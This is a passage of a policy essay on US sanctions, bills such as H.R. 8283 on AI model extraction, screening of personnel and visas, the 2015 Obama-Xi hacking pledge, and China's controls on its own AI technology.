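| Two Qiji Chuangtan venture funds, Phase I and Phase II | Funds that MiraclePlus manages | Link to MiraclePlus through ownership or control | No |
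| Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center | Partnership wholly owned by the Phase I fund | Link to MiraclePlus through ownership or control | No |

The department said Ding had told MiraclePlus about his experience with Google's internal systems and promoted his company's ability to replicate Google's AI infrastructure in China. The Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) set out five penalties for the three organisations linked to MiraclePlus in its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). It froze their American property, limited loans from American banks, blocked foreign exchange and bank transfers, and banned significant American investment. The State Department had applied the same five penalties to Operation Zero. The freeze alone bans nearly all dealings with Americans, so the other four add little. Businesses have until 19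 January 2027 to wind down certain transactions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

The sanctions came two months after a judge found too little evidence that Ding intended his theft to benefit China's government or knew that it would. The two decisions are consistent because a conviction for economic espionage requires that intent or knowledge, while sanctions under PAIPA require only a significant theft that threatens American interests, whoever gains from it. The executive decides without a trial whether a theft qualifies, and it could also rely on Ding's seven convictions for trade-secret theft, which the judge had upheld.

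The case against the companies still has weak points. Ding began copying files before PAIPA applied, and Zhisuan was at most being set up when the main series of uploads ended, so it can hardly have taken part in them. The company may have benefited if Ding used Google's secrets to attract investors, or from the files he downloaded in December 2023, but there is no public evidence that Zhisuan used them. The case against MiraclePlus is even weaker. Because the law does not require a supporter to know about the theft, an incubator can face sanctions for investing in a start-up whose founder concealed a crime.

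Ding himself was not on the list, probably because PAIPA covers only foreign persons and treats anyone in the United States as a US person.

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry attributed China's progress in AI to domestic research and open cooperation. The same article reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. The sanctions do not depend on those counts, so they can stand even if the department loses.

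### Bills and trade listings aimed at distillation

PAIPA is difficult to use against distillation because it covers only trade secrets, and a model's ordinary answers may not qualify. H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would avoid that problem by creating a separate category for "model extraction attacks". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

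The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced in April, would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out such attacks or sold access through fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze their American property. The department would also have to identify any government agencies in China, Russia or other designated countries that had given the attackers material assistance. This could help fill the largest gap in the evidence, although the findings might appear only in a classified annex.

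Supporters argue that the bill would close a loophole in export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, points out that a Chinese company short of advanced chips can distil an American model instead of training its own. Distillation replaces only part of the training, so the loophole is smaller than that argument implies.

The main objection concerns the bill's definition of an attack. Breaking a company's terms of service can qualify if those terms forbid training another model on the answers, even if the customer used his real name and paid in full. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, describes experts' concern that private contracts, which differ between companies and often change, are a poor basis for federal sanctions. The experts would sensibly change the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. As introduced, the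 bill also treats any foreign organisation that carries out an "attack" as an entity of concern, so a French university laboratory could be listed alongside DeepSeek.

The experts also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Without one, an accused company could struggle to defend itself, because the bill bars officials from publishing confidential information from American developers without the developers' permission.

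The original text also requires officials to consider adding attackers to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies, but only for attacks that occur after the first assessment. The campaigns of 2024 to 2026 would therefore not trigger this requirement. The committee later amended the bill, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the amended version as making attackers subject to export controls and sanctions. The office expected the bill to affect very few additional people and organisations, and estimated that running the programme would cost $35 million through 2031.

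The US government could add the companies to the Entity List without a new law. A listing imposes extra licence requirements on exports, re-exports and transfers of certain technologies, as CyberScoop explained when the Trump administration listed a group of Chinese computing companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October 2026.

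Z.ai's experience suggests that listing a company has limited power. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's armed forces. Anthropic nevertheless counted millions of unauthorised exchanges with Claude from the company in the summer of 2026. In September, NIST called Z.ai's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The listing may still have slowed the company's progress.

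Harsher measures would also hurt American businesses. The House committees found that American companies increasingly adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that nearly 200 US start-ups asked their government not to cut off access. The ministry also argued that some Chinese models appeared too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. That is a fair point about the newest American model, but a Chinese company could still have trained on the previous one.

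A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. One sponsor, the Republican Pat Harrigan, argues that rivals can stay six to 12 months behind for 5 to 10 per cent of American spending, then overtake if the US market falters (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Harrigan did not explain how he calculated the percentage. The bill was new in October 2026. NIST would first need a definition of a distillation attack that excludes the ordinary sharing open AI research depends on, and companies could ignore the standards.

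Victims might also sue the foreign government, but American law generally gives foreign states immunity from such suits. In *The First "State Sponsor of Mass IP Theft"*, Feith proposes letting Americans sue China's government and collect its assets. This would offer victims compensation, which sanctions do not. But victims would still need to link the theft to China's government, and China could respond by allowing similar suits against the United States.

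### Helping companies and screening people

Intelligence agencies sometimes know about a theft before the victim does, as the Dutch service apparently did in German Aksenov's case. This is the best argument for giving AI companies classified briefings. Steptoe reports that the FBI says it is ready to work with companies against economic espionage, and in November 2026 the House committees recommended sharing more information about threats. However, a classified warning is of limited use if the few employees cleared to hear it cannot tell the engineers who must act on it. Declassifying a suspicious address or a false name would often help more.

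Government hackers could also test a company's defences. They know how other states break in, so their tests would be more realistic than a commercial firm's. A company might reasonably hesitate to show an intelligence agency how to reach its most valuable model. Government institutes already test whether models can help hackers, but not whether hackers can steal the models. Neither H.R. 8283 nor the AI Cyber Defense Act would require companies to let government hackers test their defences.

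H.R. 8283 would also create a confidential channel for a company to report an account network it had found to the Commerce Department, which could then alert other developers. In July 2025, the White House had already proposed a centre for sharing warnings about AI security. The strongest objection is that sharing warnings can spread a mistaken accusation. If several companies acted on the same false alarm, an innocent start-up could lose access to every leading model at once.

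AI companies mostly vet their own staff, while the government investigates people who need access to classified information. If the government also checked everyone who can copy a frontier model's weights, it would use intelligence files that no employer can see. But those checks could easily become a test of ancestry, because officials tend to treat relatives in China as a risk. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, except under security requirements set by statute or presidential order. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against some immigrants who were entitled to work.

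Such discrimination also weakens security if it makes honest employees afraid to report a suspicious approach, and the China Initiative already frightened many scientists of Chinese descent. With checks based on access, everyone who can reach the model weights answers the same questions about money, outside jobs and foreign contacts. These checks would also cover people like Peter Williams, whose nationality would have raised no alarm.

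The United States already refuses visas to some Chinese postgraduates and researchers. An order that Donald Trump signed in May 2020, and Joe Biden kept, bars those with ties to institutions that support China's policy of military-civil fusion. Like Britain's screening scheme, the order lets officials act early, but they have only an applicant's background to go on. A rejected scientist may also take his skills to a competitor.

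In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but three months later Trump said that 600,000 of them would be welcome. A Senate bill, S. 330, would deny entry to specified groups until the president certified that Beijing had stopped supporting intellectual-property theft, according to congress.wiki. The ban might become permanent, because it would be hard for any president to certify that secret activity had ended.

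### The 2015 pledge between Obama and Xi

The pledge that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015 covered only hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It provided for no inspections or penalties, though the two countries agreed to hold regular talks between ministers and help with each other's investigations.

The security firm FireEye's count of Chinese break-ins fell by more than 80 per cent between early 2013 and mid-2016. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused all of it. Other explanations include:

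- American pressure. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, and in April 2015 Obama created the sanctions order that the Treasury later used against Operation Zero.
- Changes inside China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and campaigning against corruption, which probably stopped some officers from hacking for private profit.
- Better concealment. Work may have passed from noisy military units to more skilful hackers in the Ministry of State Security, so FireEye would have seen fewer break-ins even if the thefts continued.

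The hacking never stopped entirely. CrowdStrike reported that Chinese groups tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks after the pledge. FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. The alleged victims included more than 45 technology companies and firms that manage other businesses' computer systems. Rod Rosenstein, then the deputy attorney general, said the conduct violated China's 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation, which has not been tested at trial.

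The timing suggests that the threat of prosecution and sanctions mattered more than the signed agreement, but the reorganisation in China happened during the same years, and no study can cleanly separate their effects. At best, the United States gained a few years of less frequent or less visible hacking. Those years came before language models were worth stealing, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would now give up something it values so highly.

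### Spying for security and spying for profit

The pledge is based on a distinction the United States has long promoted between spying for national security, which all major powers do, and stealing secrets to help companies. In January 2014 Obama ordered American agencies not to collect foreign trade secrets to give US companies a competitive advantage, and Biden kept that rule in 2022. The agencies may still collect commercial secrets to protect national security. An American agency could therefore hack DeepSeek to learn what its models can do for China's armed forces, as long as it did not pass DeepSeek's training methods to OpenAI.

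This distinction works badly for AI because the same model weights can help an army plan an attack and a company sell software. If China's armed forces stole a model for military use, Beijing could argue that the theft did not break the pledge, even if a Chinese company later got a copy. The distinction also favours the United States, whose companies already lead in many technologies and have less to gain from a rival's secrets.

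China says the United States does the same. In 2014, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network and obtained source code for some of its products. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese army and to spy on countries that bought its equipment. The documents are good evidence that a state stole Chinese technology, and they are much stronger than most evidence of Chinese theft from the United States because they come from the agency's own files. They did not show that the NSA gave the code to Huawei's American competitors.

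In December 2024 China's national cybersecurity centre, CNCERT, accused American intelligence of stealing trade secrets from a materials research institute and a technology company. Neither case was clearly about AI. CNCERT published technical details, but no evidence that an American company had benefited. Like many American accusations, CNCERT's rests largely on a government's attribution that outsiders cannot check.

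### How China protects its own AI

China now has valuable AI of its own, and its government has begun to restrict what leaves the country. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms and several other AI technologies to its list of exports that need a licence. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, which depends on such an algorithm. A revised counter-espionage law, in force since July 2023, extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets to other documents and data related to national security, which could include an AI company's unpublished work.

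The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that US authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. Those who travelled anyway reportedly had to declare their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. In March, The Information, a technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed their passports to the company's owner. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has published no such travel rule.

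China's limits on travel may stop a researcher from revealing a training method in conversation, which security software cannot do. They also isolate Chinese scientists from colleagues and make a career at home less attractive, and American visa rules have similar effects in the United States. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly also considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would deprive American companies of cheap models they now use and American researchers of a lawful way to study Chinese work.
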